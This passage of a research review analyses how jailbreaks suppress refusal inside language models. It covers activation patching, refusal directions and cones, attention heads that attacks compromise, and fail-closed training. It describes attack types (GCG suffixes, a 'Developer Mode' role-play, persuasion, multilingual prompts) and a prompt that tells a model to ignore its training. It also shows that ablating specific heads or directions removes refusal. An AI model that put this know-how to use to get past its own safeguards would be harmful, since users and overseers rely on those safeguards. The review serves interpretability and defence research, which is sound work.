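Attention patterns alone can't distinguish these possibilities. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) describes two mechanisms that produce similar attention patterns. In one, a head suppresses its own update by attending to a token that contributes nothing. In the other, the sink gathers information from across the text and passes it on. A suffix that used the first mechanism would only keep the harmful request from registering, while one that used the second could supply a signal of its own.

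The high dominance scores suggest that the suffix adds a signal of its own, since a token that contributes nothing would have a low score however much attention it received. A direct test would remove the suffix's contributions but keep all the attention weights unchanged, so that the request's share stayed at 30%. Hijacking suppression appears to come close to this, because it shrinks the contributions without giving the freed attention to the request. Its large effect suggests that lost attention isn't the whole explanation. The two mechanisms could still operate together in different heads of the same model, and blocking every connection from the suffix to the template tokens would disable both.

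## Small internal changes that restore refusal

Blocking every connection from a suffix to the template tokens is a very large intervention. In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja look for much smaller ones. Their method, LOCA, takes one successful jailbreak and searches a single layer for a few activation changes that make the model refuse again.

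### Sparse autoencoder directions

LOCA changes activations only along directions that a person can try to interpret. The directions come from a sparse autoencoder. As *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) explains, this is a separate neural network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations while keeping most of its own units inactive for any given input. Unit $k$ has a strength $f_k(h)$, which depends on the activation $h$, and a fixed direction $v_k$. With a constant vector $b$, the reconstruction is

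$$h \approx b + \sum_k f_k(h)\, v_k.$$

A sparse autoencoder has many more directions than an activation has numbers. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used one eight times as wide as Llama-3.1-8B's activations, which gives 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 directions. Because only a few units are active at once, many of them seem to correspond to something recognisable, such as requests for computer code. Researchers or a language model label a direction by reading the texts that activate its unit most strongly.

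These labels can be wrong, and the autoencoder can reconstruct activations poorly. The autoencoder in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) accounted for only half the variance of the activations. LOCA avoids the reconstruction problem because it edits the original activation and takes only the directions from the autoencoder. Its labels can still mislead, because a label describes when a unit is active, and moving the activation along $v_k$ may have a different effect, particularly since the directions overlap.

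### How LOCA chooses its changes

LOCA compares a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version of the same request that it answers. The search has four steps:

1. Match each token of the jailbreak to a token of the refused request. Template tokens match their exact counterparts.
2. For every token and every direction, estimate how far a patch there would bring the probabilities for the first reply token back to those of the refused request.
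3. Apply the patch with the best estimate.
4. Recalculate all the estimates with that patch in place, and repeat for up to 20 patches.

Each patch replaces the activation's component along one direction $v$ (of length one) and leaves the rest alone. If $h_i$ is the jailbreak's activation at token $i$ and $h'_i$ is the activation at the matched token of the refused request, the patched activation is

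$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \big(v \cdot (h'_i - h_i)\big)\, v.$$

For example, if $v = (1, 0)$, $h_i = (1, 5)$ and $h'_i = (4, 2)$, the patched activation is (4, 5).

Trying every patch would take too long, since a 670-token jailbreak and 32,768 directions allow about 22 million of them. LOCA estimates their effects from a gradient instead. Let $L$ be the KL divergence between the two sets of first-token probabilities, a measure that is zero when they are identical. To first order, a patch changes $L$ by

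$$\Delta L \approx (v \cdot \nabla_{h_i} L)\,\big(v \cdot (h'_i - h_i)\big).$$

If the gradient along $v$ is −2 and the patch would move the activation by 1.5, the estimate is their product, −3. Unlike Token Highlighter's influence score, this estimate keeps its sign and includes the change the patch would make.

Kumar and Ahuja also compared these estimates with the real effects of 28,000 patches on Llama. The correlation was 0.81, which is reasonably good for a first-order estimate, although it covers only patches that LOCA had selected. The errors were largest at layer 3, the earliest layer they tested.

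### How many changes it took

The jailbreaks came from the dataset in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, which contains 10,800 attempts using 35 attack methods. Kumar and Ahuja kept pairs in which the model refused the plain request and the jailbreak succeeded, then sampled 50 pairs for each comparison.

On Llama, LOCA restored refusal with an average of six to eight patches in the early layers, and from layer 7 it succeeded on every pair. Gemma needed 12 to 16 patches in the early layers, and the success rate reached 100% only at layer 17. In additional tests, Gemma 2 needed an average of 12 patches and Qwen needed 10. Qwen's refusals returned only around layer 22. The average of six in the paper's abstract is therefore close to the best case.

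Two earlier methods, one of them by Yeo and colleagues, often failed to restore refusal even after 20 patches, but Kumar and Ahuja had to adapt both to the task. Yeo and colleagues designed theirs to make a model comply, by reversing about 20 directions throughout the prompt and the reply. They considered only directions close to the refusal direction, because their ranking otherwise picked up irrelevant ones. The adapted version changes one direction at one token at a time, and its published formula doesn't include the restriction to nearby directions. The comparison shows that LOCA is better at this task, but it is weaker evidence about Yeo and colleagues' original method.

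### Why recalculating helps

The earlier methods rank all the patches once and average the gradient over the tokens. Kumar and Ahuja tested these two features separately on Gemma. One variant of LOCA averaged the gradient, and another kept a separate gradient for each token but ranked the patches only once. Full LOCA beat both on every measure.

Ranking the directions only once could waste many of the 20 patches, because directions overlap. Suppose the activations of the refused request and the jailbreak differ by (5, 0) at some token, and two of the autoencoder's directions are (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28). The difference is 5 along the first direction and 4.8 along the second, so both might rank near the top. But once the experimenter has patched the first, no difference remains along the second, so patching it does nothing.

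Patches at different tokens can also interfere, since later layers combine information from several positions. In this invented example, P and Q restore the same signal, while R restores another:

| Patch | Estimated fall in $L$ at the start | Estimated fall after applying P |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3.0 | already applied |
| Q | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| R | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A method that ranks once would choose P and Q, for a total fall of 3.1, while LOCA would choose P and R, for a total fall of 4.5. LOCA is slower but still practical, taking about seven seconds per jailbreak compared with two for the earlier methods.

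### From the request to the template

In early layers, LOCA mostly patches tokens in the user's message. In the middle layers it shifts towards the template tokens, although it still selects some tokens in the message. Kumar and Ahuja found this pattern on both Llama and Gemma. They interpret it as the model using the message to determine whether to refuse, then carrying the result to later positions. This fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that suffixes act through the template tokens, though in earlier layers the relevant information is mostly in the user's message.

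The middle-layer patches were also almost all at punctuation, partly because Kumar and Ahuja count every template token as punctuation. But they also found patches at punctuation marks inside the user's message.

One of their examples is a role-play prompt that puts the model in a supposed "Developer Mode" and asks about acquiring firearms illegally. Two patches at layer 11 restored refusal. The first, at a template token, strengthened a direction associated with harmful requests, and the second, at a punctuation mark, weakened a direction associated with harmless coding requests. They conclude that the jailbreak suppressed a signal of harm and made the request resemble an ordinary coding task.

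At layer 3, the same jailbreak needed five patches, and the explanation was much less clear. The first patch weakened a direction with no obvious meaning. The last strengthened one associated with harmless questions, yet the model then refused. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that direction. The jailbreak needed two patches at another layer, so the number of patches can't be the number of mechanisms behind it.

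### Small, but not necessarily minimal

LOCA is a greedy search. It picks the best single patch at each step without considering combinations, so it can select more patches than necessary. Suppose refusal returns once $L$ has fallen by 6. Patch P alone lowers $L$ by 4, while S and T lower it by 3 each and by 6 together. Once P is applied, S and T each lower it by only 1 more. LOCA would choose P first and then need both S and T, although S and T alone were enough.

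An experimenter could catch this case by undoing each patch in turn after the search and leaving it undone if the model still refuses. The remaining patches would be the internal equivalent of a minimal blocking set. Other minimal sets could still exist, and rerunning the search without the chosen directions would show whether a completely different one also restores refusal.

Six patches could all contribute to one refusal signal later in the model, so finding several patches doesn't imply several pathways. Yeo and colleagues found that directions associated with harmful content help activate directions associated with refusal. Suppressing the harm directions suppressed refusal-related ones at a rate of 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama, compared with 0.05 and 0.19 for random directions.

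The layer-3 example looks like this kind of addition. The divergence after each of the five patches was 4.03, 2.71, 0.99, 0.77 and 0.40, so each patch brought the model closer to refusing. If the jailbreak had five fully redundant pathways, blocking the first four would have changed almost nothing. But LOCA is more likely to select patches with an immediate effect, so it would tend to miss redundant pathways even if they existed. If two patches work only in combination, the estimated effect of each can be zero.

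### Restoring refusal and explaining compliance

LOCA copies information from a refused run into a successful jailbreak, so it is a form of noising and tests only necessity. It doesn't include denoising, which would copy the jailbreak's values along the same directions into the refused request. If the model then complied, the changes would also be sufficient for the jailbreak, and the case for calling them an explanation of its success would be much stronger.

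Without it, the patches might just add a strong refusal signal, as adding the refusal direction can. This is less likely with LOCA because it only restores values from a real run in which the model refused the request.

However, when Kumar and Ahuja matched the tokens in the user's message at random as a check, LOCA worked about as well, which makes the problem harder to dismiss. They found this counterintuitive and suggest that most tokens of the refused request carry a similar safety signal. If so, LOCA may work by copying a general sign of harm from almost any of those tokens, rather than by reversing what the jailbreak did to a particular word. Patching the same values into harmless requests would test this. If the model refused those too, the patches would be a general trigger for refusal.

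### The first token only

LOCA's search targets only the first token of the reply. On Llama, the replies to the plain request and the jailbreak began with the same word in 102 of 1,018 eligible pairs, and on Gemma 2 in 82 of 1,504. In these cases the objective is already small, so LOCA has little to correct. One jailbreak had the model begin with a refusal and then comply in a second voice. Another asked for a numbered list beginning with the Roman numeral "I", and many refusals also begin with "I". Kumar and Ahuja argue that such cases are uncommon and mostly confined to a few types of jailbreak.

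A direction that restores the first token doesn't necessarily control the decision to refuse, even when the opening words differ. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares refusals with wrong answers and breaks its refusal direction into several features, including ones for apology and polite phrasing. The study tested the causal effect of only one feature, the one that writes the opening token. That feature was active in every refusal but also in 49% of the wrong answers, so it isn't specific to refusing.

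Kumar and Ahuja judged full replies for 50 of the Llama jailbreaks, and LOCA stopped more of them than the earlier methods did at every layer. But they applied all 20 patches before generating those replies, so the result doesn't show that the first six patches, which were usually enough to change the opening, would have kept the model refusing.

### Refusal trajectories

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Token Highlighter researchers) tried to locate refusal by inducing it on harmless prompts in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*. They paired prompts such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?" and copied activations from the harmful run into the harmless one. If the model then refused to explain how to make a cake, the copied activations were sufficient for refusal in that context.

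Copying the activation at the harmful word restored refusal even in early layers, as expected, because that activation carries the information that the request is about a bomb. Copying the activation at the next token, which the paper calls the refusal onset, had almost no effect in early layers but a very strong effect in intermediate layers. The effect weakened over the following tokens and partly recovered at the last one. The paper calls this pattern a refusal trajectory and reports it across 40 pairs of prompts.

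A larger test with 160 pairs compared the onset with the last token on two models of three billion parameters. On Llama, copying one token across three layers caused refusals more than 60% of the time at the best layer for the onset, and about 30% for the last token. Copying a window of six tokens increased the effect, and the last token then did slightly better than the onset. But the prompts were short, so six tokens counted back from the end often included the onset, and the larger window no longer separates the two locations.

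Hu, Wang and colleagues conclude that the model constructs its refusal just after the harmful word. Their experiment is also consistent with a simpler explanation, in which attention carries the meaning of "bomb" into the next token and the model computes its refusal later. Copying the activation would make the harmless request look harmful in either case. They acknowledge that their evidence concerns what is sufficient for refusal and doesn't identify the attention heads or other components that refusal needs.

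The tracing experiment didn't involve jailbreaks either. A suffix comes after the onset, so it can't alter the activations there. Copying those activations from the refused run into a suffix jailbreak would therefore change nothing.

Their detector, SALO, gives some evidence that this information survives. It is a small neural network that reads activations from every token position across a range of middle layers. They compared it with a detector that measures a refusal direction only at the last token. They set the thresholds so that each detector wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark.

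| Detector | Llama, plain requests | Llama, GCG | Qwen, plain requests | Qwen, GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction at last token | 13.3% | 0.4% | 50.4% | 0.0% |
| SALO | 98.3% | 85.4% | 99.0% | 88.3% |

The last-token detector found half the plain harmful requests on Qwen but none of the GCG prompts, which is consistent with suffixes suppressing the signal at that position. On Llama it already performed poorly without a suffix, so its failure on GCG prompts is weaker evidence of this. Some of SALO's advantage may also come from being far more flexible than a single direction. SALO's success shows only that the activations still contain signs of a harmful request.

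### The refusal cliff in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, which gives them more opportunity to change course. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict from an activation whether the model would refuse. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the probe's refusal score rose and stayed high during the chain of thought, then fell sharply at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning just before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff.

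The researchers interpret this as the model intending to refuse and then suppressing that intention. The probe can't establish this, because all its examples of refusal came from harmful prompts and all its other examples came from harmless prompts with ordinary answers. It may have learned to recognise harmful subject matter instead of refusal, in which case the high scores during the reasoning would show only that the model was considering something harmful. The researchers also trained the probe at the last token before the answer, where a low score is unsurprising in a model that goes on to comply.

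Their intervention is more informative. They used the probe to find the attention heads whose individual contributions at the cliff lowered the refusal score most, then set the output of those heads to zero. Removing 3% of heads this way brought the ASR below 10%. Without any intervention, the ASR on JailbreakBench was 32.0% and 31.2% for two of the models, versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. If the 3% refers to all heads, that is about 31 of the Llama version's 1,024.

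A fairly small group of heads seems to help these models comply, although some of the harmless replies may be nonsense rather than refusals. Yin and colleagues rescaled the outputs to reduce this risk, and avoided removing 10% of heads when generating replies because the text might have become incoherent. They also mention that backup heads may have hidden part of the effect.

Shortening the chain of thought made the cliff smaller and refusals more common, so the heads may be responding to something in the model's own reasoning that favours answering. Because JailbreakBench consists of plain harmful requests, the push towards compliance there didn't come from a jailbreak in the prompt.

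*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* studies prompts that ask a hazardous multiple-choice question and demand a single letter as the answer, which models rarely refuse. Removing the attention heads that promote the answer letter raised a measure of refusal probability on Llama from about 0.007 to 0.05, while removing the same number of random heads from the same layers barely changed it. The effect was weaker on Qwen3-8B. These heads do suppress refusal, but Llama's measured refusal probability was still only about 5% without them, so most of what kept it from refusing must be in other parts of the model, or other parts must take over when these heads are removed.

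## Evidence for several separable mechanisms

Most of the experiments so far treat refusal as one signal that a jailbreak suppresses. Several research groups have instead tried to divide refusal into parts that can fail separately. Evidence that refusal has several parts wouldn't by itself show that a jailbreak works through several pathways.

If refusal depends on a series of steps with no backup, disabling any one of them is enough to prevent it. One jailbreak might disable the recognition of harm and another the decision to refuse, which would be variation between prompts. A jailbreak with redundant pathways would disable both steps at once, so repairing only one would not restore refusal.

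### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind *SoK*) compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last template token. Both positions can attend to the whole instruction. But leaving out the template tokens reduced refusals of AdvBench requests from 100% to 85.3% on Llama 2 and from 96.0% to 58.9% on Llama 3, which led the researchers to suspect that the two positions hold different information.

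One experiment computed two average activations, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. It then compared these averages with the activations for the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the end of the instruction, the harmful requests it answered mostly resembled other harmful requests, but at the last template token they resembled other answered requests. The harmless requests it refused showed the reverse pattern, resembling other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and other refused requests at the last template token.

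The difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, measured at the end of the instruction, gives a harmfulness direction. On Llama 2, this direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless instructions, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

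A further experiment separated the two directions more clearly. The researchers followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions shifted the model's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

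The same kind of intervention had opposite effects, which is good evidence for two signals but not for two parallel pathways. The simplest interpretation is that recognising harm leads to refusal, which fits Yeo and colleagues' finding that suppressing harm-related directions also weakens refusal-related ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, so several harm signals may feed one refusal signal.

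They then looked at successful jailbreaks of three types. The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts whose activations still fell on the harmful side at the end of the instruction, averaged over layers:

| Model | GCG suffixes | Persuasive rewriting | Jailbreak templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Suffixes seem to prevent refusal while leaving the harm signal in place, whereas persuasion often weakens the harm signal too. Templates do one or the other depending on the model. This suggests that prompts differ in how they work, but the researchers only measured the signals and didn't restore them. A persuasive rewrite also changes the wording of the request, so a lower harm score may partly reflect milder text. The suffix result is informative only if they took the measurement at the end of the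 suffix, as their definition implies, because a suffix can't change activations in the request before it.

Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, applied the same distinction to requests in 18 languages. On Llama 3.1, the average ASR for translated requests rose from about 8% in the languages with the most training data to over 70% in those with less. In most languages, a probe could still separate harmful requests from matched harmless ones, even where the model often complied. Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the harm signal is present but too poorly aligned with the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In their account, changing a request's script works because the harm signal itself is lost, while mixing languages works because it disrupts how the model identifies the language.

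That would also be variation between prompts, with different alterations failing at different stages. However, they trained a separate probe for each language, and a probe can find a difference that the model never uses. They also counted a reply as a success if it was coherent and a classifier didn't label it a refusal. A model that misunderstood the request would count as jailbroken, and misunderstandings are most likely in the languages the model knows least well.

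### Cones of refusal directions

Arditi and colleagues calculated a refusal direction from average activations. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead searched for directions by their effects. A direction qualified if removing it made a model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it barely changed ordinary answers.

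They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Given perpendicular directions $b_1, \dots, b_N$, the region consists of every mixture without negative weights:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}.$$

This is a cone. If $b_1 = (1, 0)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1)$, it includes (3, 4) but not (3, −4). Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they studied. The weakest directions became less effective as the dimension increased, especially in smaller models.

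Perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers, so a five-dimensional cone doesn't imply five mechanisms. Suppose an activation has a component of 2 along $v$ and 1 along a perpendicular direction $r$, and the next layer adds half of the $v$ component to the $r$ component. The $r$ component becomes 2, but if an experimenter removes $v$ first, it stays at 1. Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of change along a perpendicular direction when they removed the standard refusal direction, and along the standard direction when they removed the perpendicular one.

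They therefore proposed a stricter test. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if removing either one leaves the activation's cosine with the other unchanged at every layer:

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda}, \mu\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda\big).$$

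Adding this condition to the search produced several directions that were nearly independent of the standard one and of each other. Each further direction had less effect on its own, but all of them outperformed random vectors. On Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together steadily raised the attack success rate, which exceeded the result for the standard direction once four or more were removed. Removing several standard directions taken from different layers did not produce this gain.

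Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that multiple distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But separate signals that add to a single score would produce the same results. As with tokens that add to one score, removing one of two signals might stop the model from refusing a mild request but not a more alarming one, so refusal would look redundant only for the alarming request. The independence test can't rule this out, because it checks whether the signals affect each other, not whether they later feed into the same score.

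Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction on the same target replies, which they had generated using the standard refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

In another experiment, choosing the most effective direction for each request from a few samples worked better than sampling the same number of replies with one direction, which hints that different requests depend on different directions. Suffixes optimised partly to weaken the first independent direction succeeded in 36% of attacks. Text can therefore affect that direction, but the search also rewarded affirmative replies, so the suffixes may have worked through the usual direction. The study gives fairly good evidence that refusal has several separable contributions, but only a hint that these vary between prompts. It doesn't show whether a single jailbreak has redundant pathways.

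### Whether attacks share predictive features

If all jailbreaks worked in the same way, we might expect a classifier trained on some types of attack to recognise success in others. Kirch and colleagues tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, whose dataset LOCA also used. They trained probes on activations at the last prompt token to predict whether each jailbreak would succeed. When training and test prompts came from the same attack methods, accuracy was above 80% on three of five models and at least 70% on the other two.

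Kirch and colleagues then repeatedly trained probes on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested them on the tenth. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. Ministral, which the paper describes as lacking safety fine-tuning, was an exception. They conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of prompts.

The conclusion may be right, but a probe can predict success without detecting its cause. Success rates varied widely between attacks; on the Ministral model, the median was 26% and the best was over 90%. If a training set had equal numbers of prompts from one attack that works 90% of the time and another that works 10% of the time, a probe that identified only which attack was used would be 90% accurate. On a new attack that resembles the first but works only 20% of the time, the probe would always predict success and be right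 20% of the time. It would do worse than guessing even if all three attacks suppressed the same signal. Balancing successes and failures within each attack, not just across the whole dataset, would prevent this.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to guide changes to activations, and compliance moved in the predicted direction. Non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones. These interventions show that the features can influence compliance, but not that different attacks need different features, because the researchers tested them on 100 plain harmful requests. Ball and colleagues found that a vector from one class of jailbreaks weakens others, which points towards a shared mechanism. The probe results therefore suggest, but don't establish, variation between prompts, and they don't address redundancy.

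### Attention heads that attacks suppress

Yin, Han and Li (2026), a different group from the one that described the refusal cliff, looked for the components that jailbreaks disable. They traced the refusal direction backwards through the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to estimate how much each head contributes to refusal at the end of the prompt. Their paper, *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, was an oral presentation at the machine learning conference ICML.

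They compared three sets of prompts: harmless instructions, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreak versions of those requests. Of about 10,000 attack samples, only 176 on Llama 3 and 378 on Llama 2 provided suitable pairs. To compare a head's contributions on two sets, they calculated the overlap of the two distributions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they share no values:

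$$\text{OVL} = \int \min\big(p_1(x), p_2(x)\big)\,dx.$$

They kept the heads whose overlap between harmless and harmful prompts was below 0.5, then checked which of these changed substantially under attack. They called these heads adversarially compromised if their contribution to refusal fell and safety-aligned if it rose. Llama 3 had 21 compromised and 17 safety-aligned heads among the 416 they examined, and Llama 2 had 20 and 19 among 480. More than 60% of the compromised heads were in the first four layers, while the safety-aligned heads were mostly in layers 5–12.

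Suppressing the compromised heads on plain harmful requests raised the attack success rate from about zero to 99.5% on Llama 3 and 83.7% on Llama 2. Suppressing equal numbers of random heads gave 4.0% and 10.2%, so disturbing any 20 or so heads isn't enough. This control doesn't show that the compromised heads differ from other heads that influence refusal, because most random heads probably contribute little to it. A closer comparison would use heads that respond strongly to harmful requests but that attacks don't affect, of which the study identified 80 in Llama 3.

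Yin, Han and Li say that suppressing these heads is sufficient to bypass refusal, but that real attacks may use other pathways. To test whether a jailbreak depends on this suppression, an experimenter would restore the heads' normal contributions during the attack and check whether the model refuses again.

The researchers also divided each head's contribution between the tokens of the harmful request and those of the attack template, meaning the text that the attack adds, not the chat-format markers. The request's tokens had similar effects on both kinds of head. The attack's tokens had a median contribution of about −1.5 standard deviations to the compromised heads and +1.5 to the safety-aligned ones. Part of this contrast follows from the definitions, because the researchers had sorted heads by whether their total contribution fell or rose under attack. If the request's share was similar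 in both groups, the attack's share had to differ, so the informative finding is the similarity of the request's share.

The claim that safety signals persist in the middle layers also needs qualification. Under attack, the average size of the middle-layer activations fell by 44% on Llama 2 and 28% on Llama 3, compared with plain harmful requests. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads lowered the remaining activity by another 18% and 14%, respectively, so these heads contribute to it but don't account for most of it. The average ignores sign, so it also counts activity that opposes refusal.

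Still, a detector that reads a broader set of internal signals reached a weighted F1 score of 0.888 on Llama 3, slightly above the 0.880 of WildGuard, a dedicated safety classifier. Like SALO's results, this suggests that evidence of harm survives many attacks. But that evidence evidently isn't enough to make the model refuse once the compromised heads are suppressed, so the study doesn't show redundant pathways. It also pools GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and many-shot attacks, so it can't show whether these attacks suppress different heads.

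### Rerouting in attribution graphs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) tried to map whole pathways through Llama-2-7B-Chat. The nodes of an attribution graph are internal features, and its edges are estimates of how strongly one feature influences another. They built one graph for a harmless prompt and another for an attack prompt, then measured how the graphs differed.

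They scored a path by multiplying the weights of its edges. If $A(p;x)$ is the score of path $p$ on the harmless prompt and $A(p;\tilde x)$ is its score on the attack, path rerouting is the average of

$$R(p) = \frac{|A(p;\tilde x) - A(p;x)|}{A(p;x)}$$

over the 20 highest-scoring paths for the harmless prompt (with a tiny constant added to the denominator). A path whose score falls from 0.4 to 0.1 has a rerouting value of 0.75.

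| Measure | Correlation with success | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path rerouting | 0.461 | 0.189 to 0.722 | 0.010 |
| Overall graph deviation | 0.210 | 0.010 to 0.483 | 0.264 |
| New features under attack | 0.163 | −0.070 to 0.605 | 0.389 |
| Suppressed safety features | −0.127 | −0.227 to −0.003 | 0.503 |

Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks reroute computation rather than simply switching off safety features. But the correlations behind this conclusion come from 30 pairs of prompts, and only four of the attacks succeeded. Based on the published averages, the mean rerouting value was roughly 1.2 for the four successes and 0.56 for the 26 failures, so a change in one or two outcomes could considerably change the correlation between rerouting and success. An appendix extends the analysis to 500 more pairs.

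Multiplying the p-value by four, a simple correction for testing four measures, gives 0.04, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05. But the paper also compares how often branching and chain-like patterns appear in the graphs of successful and failed attacks, and counting those two comparisons would raise the corrected value to 0.06. The intervals for graph deviation and suppressed safety features exclude zero despite those measures' large p-values, although the paper says that only the interval for path rerouting does. With so few successful attacks, neither the p-values nor the intervals are very reliable.

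Some of the prompts are also poor tests of a jailbreak. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks the model to explain photosynthesis, while the attack tells it to ignore its training and comply with all requests. The attack contains no harmful request, so its failure doesn't mean that the model refused anything dangerous. In another pair, the harmless prompt asks about gravity, and the attack moves from gravity to falling, then asks for an engineer's view of how someone might make a building collapse. The model began to answer as an engineering consultant, and the researchers counted this as a success. The question could have a harmful purpose, but a demolition engineer could also ask it.

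The change of topic is also a problem, because comparing an explanation of gravity with a question about collapsing buildings measures the effect of the new subject together with any effect of the jailbreak. The paper reports that a rerouting value of 0.8 separated successes from failures even among attacks that gradually change the subject. This partly addresses the problem, but a cut-off fitted to so few successes needs testing on new prompts. LOCA avoids the problem by comparing a jailbreak with a refused version of the same request.

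In each of the four successful attacks, Wagle and colleagues set the three features that had increased most to zero, but the model still didn't refuse. They suggest that other features compensated. The three features may instead have been irrelevant, since the researchers chose them by how much they changed rather than by their effect on the reply. With only four attempts, an intervention that works about half the time could also fail every time. So the study doesn't establish redundancy or variation between prompts, but it gives a reason to test whole paths as well as individual features.

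### A causal graph of prompt features

*A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of jailbreaks in the prompts. The researchers combined 100 jailbreak templates with 50 harmful queries and ran the 5,000 prompts on seven models, which gave 35,000 attempts. They used software and GPT-4o to label 37 readable features of the prompts, such as length, tone and the number of languages, then trained a neural network to learn a graph with arrows between these features and the types of response. According to the graph, the direct causes of jailbreaks include the number of steps in the task and giving the model an idealised positive character.

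Learning such a graph from data, called causal discovery, usually requires several assumptions that correlations alone can't confirm. One is that no unmeasured factor influences both a feature and the outcome. Suppose skilled template writers tend to specify more steps and also choose more convincing wording. If the wording makes the jailbreak succeed and none of the 37 features captures it, the graph may show the number of steps as the cause instead.

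Another common assumption, faithfulness, is that causal effects don't cancel exactly. If a feature made refusal more likely in one way and less likely in another by the same amount, it would show no overall association with jailbreak success, and the method could omit both effects. The method also assumes that there are no causal loops, that its mathematical model fits the data, and that the labels are accurate.

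The number of attempts overstates how informative the dataset is. Many features describe the template, so their values are the same in all 350 attempts that use it. For those features, there are only 100 different templates to learn from, and many features probably occur together. Researchers can edit prompts freely, so they could avoid several of these assumptions by changing one feature at random while keeping the rest of the template fixed.

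Pan and colleagues also use the graph in a guardrail designed to extract the real intent from a disguised request. They report that their causal approach works better than non-causal ones. However, a guardrail could be useful even if some of the causal arrows in the graph were wrong, because recognising a disguise only requires features that reliably accompany it.

Even a correct graph of this kind would leave out the model's internal signals, so two prompt features could be separate direct causes in the graph and still suppress the same refusal signal. The results are compatible with redundant pathways and with variation between prompts, but they aren't evidence for either.

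### Training refusal to survive partial failure

In engineering, a system fails closed if a partial fault leaves it in its safe state, like a gate that stays locked when the power goes out. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) argue that ordinary models fail open, because disabling one refusal direction is often enough to make them comply. They confirmed this on four models with 200 harmful prompts. They also found that six types of jailbreak all weakened the standard refusal direction, by up to 83%.

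Their remedy is to train the model to refuse without the mechanisms it already has. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a direction that the current model needs in order to refuse.
2. Remove this direction and all those found in earlier rounds from the activations.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with those directions missing, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

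If $Q_k$ is a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first $k$ directions, the removal step changes an activation $h$ to

$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h.$$

For example, removing the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) from the activation (4, 2, 5) leaves (0, 0, 5), and the model has to learn to refuse using what remains. Coalson and Hong ran ten rounds.

Across five models and six types of attack, the average attack success rate fell from 28.4% to 1.6%. Four other training-based defences averaged between 2.1% and 11.1%, although the difference from the best of them wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.051). The new models also complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, compared with 70.5–77.8% for the other defences. However, one type of attack still worked 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B.

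Coalson and Hong tested whether the training had created backups by comparing it on Llama 3 with a variant that removed only the latest direction in each round. They added each direction separately to activations on harmless prompts to see whether it could cause refusals, then removed the directions cumulatively on harmful prompts.

| Directions removed during training | Directions that cut compliance below 80% | Directions that cut compliance below 10% | ASR with all ten removed |
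|---|---|---|---|
| All found so far | 5 | 3 | 1% |
| Latest only | 5 | 1 | 97% |

Both models had several directions that could cause refusals, but only one model could still refuse without them. This shows that having several refusal directions doesn't guarantee a backup.

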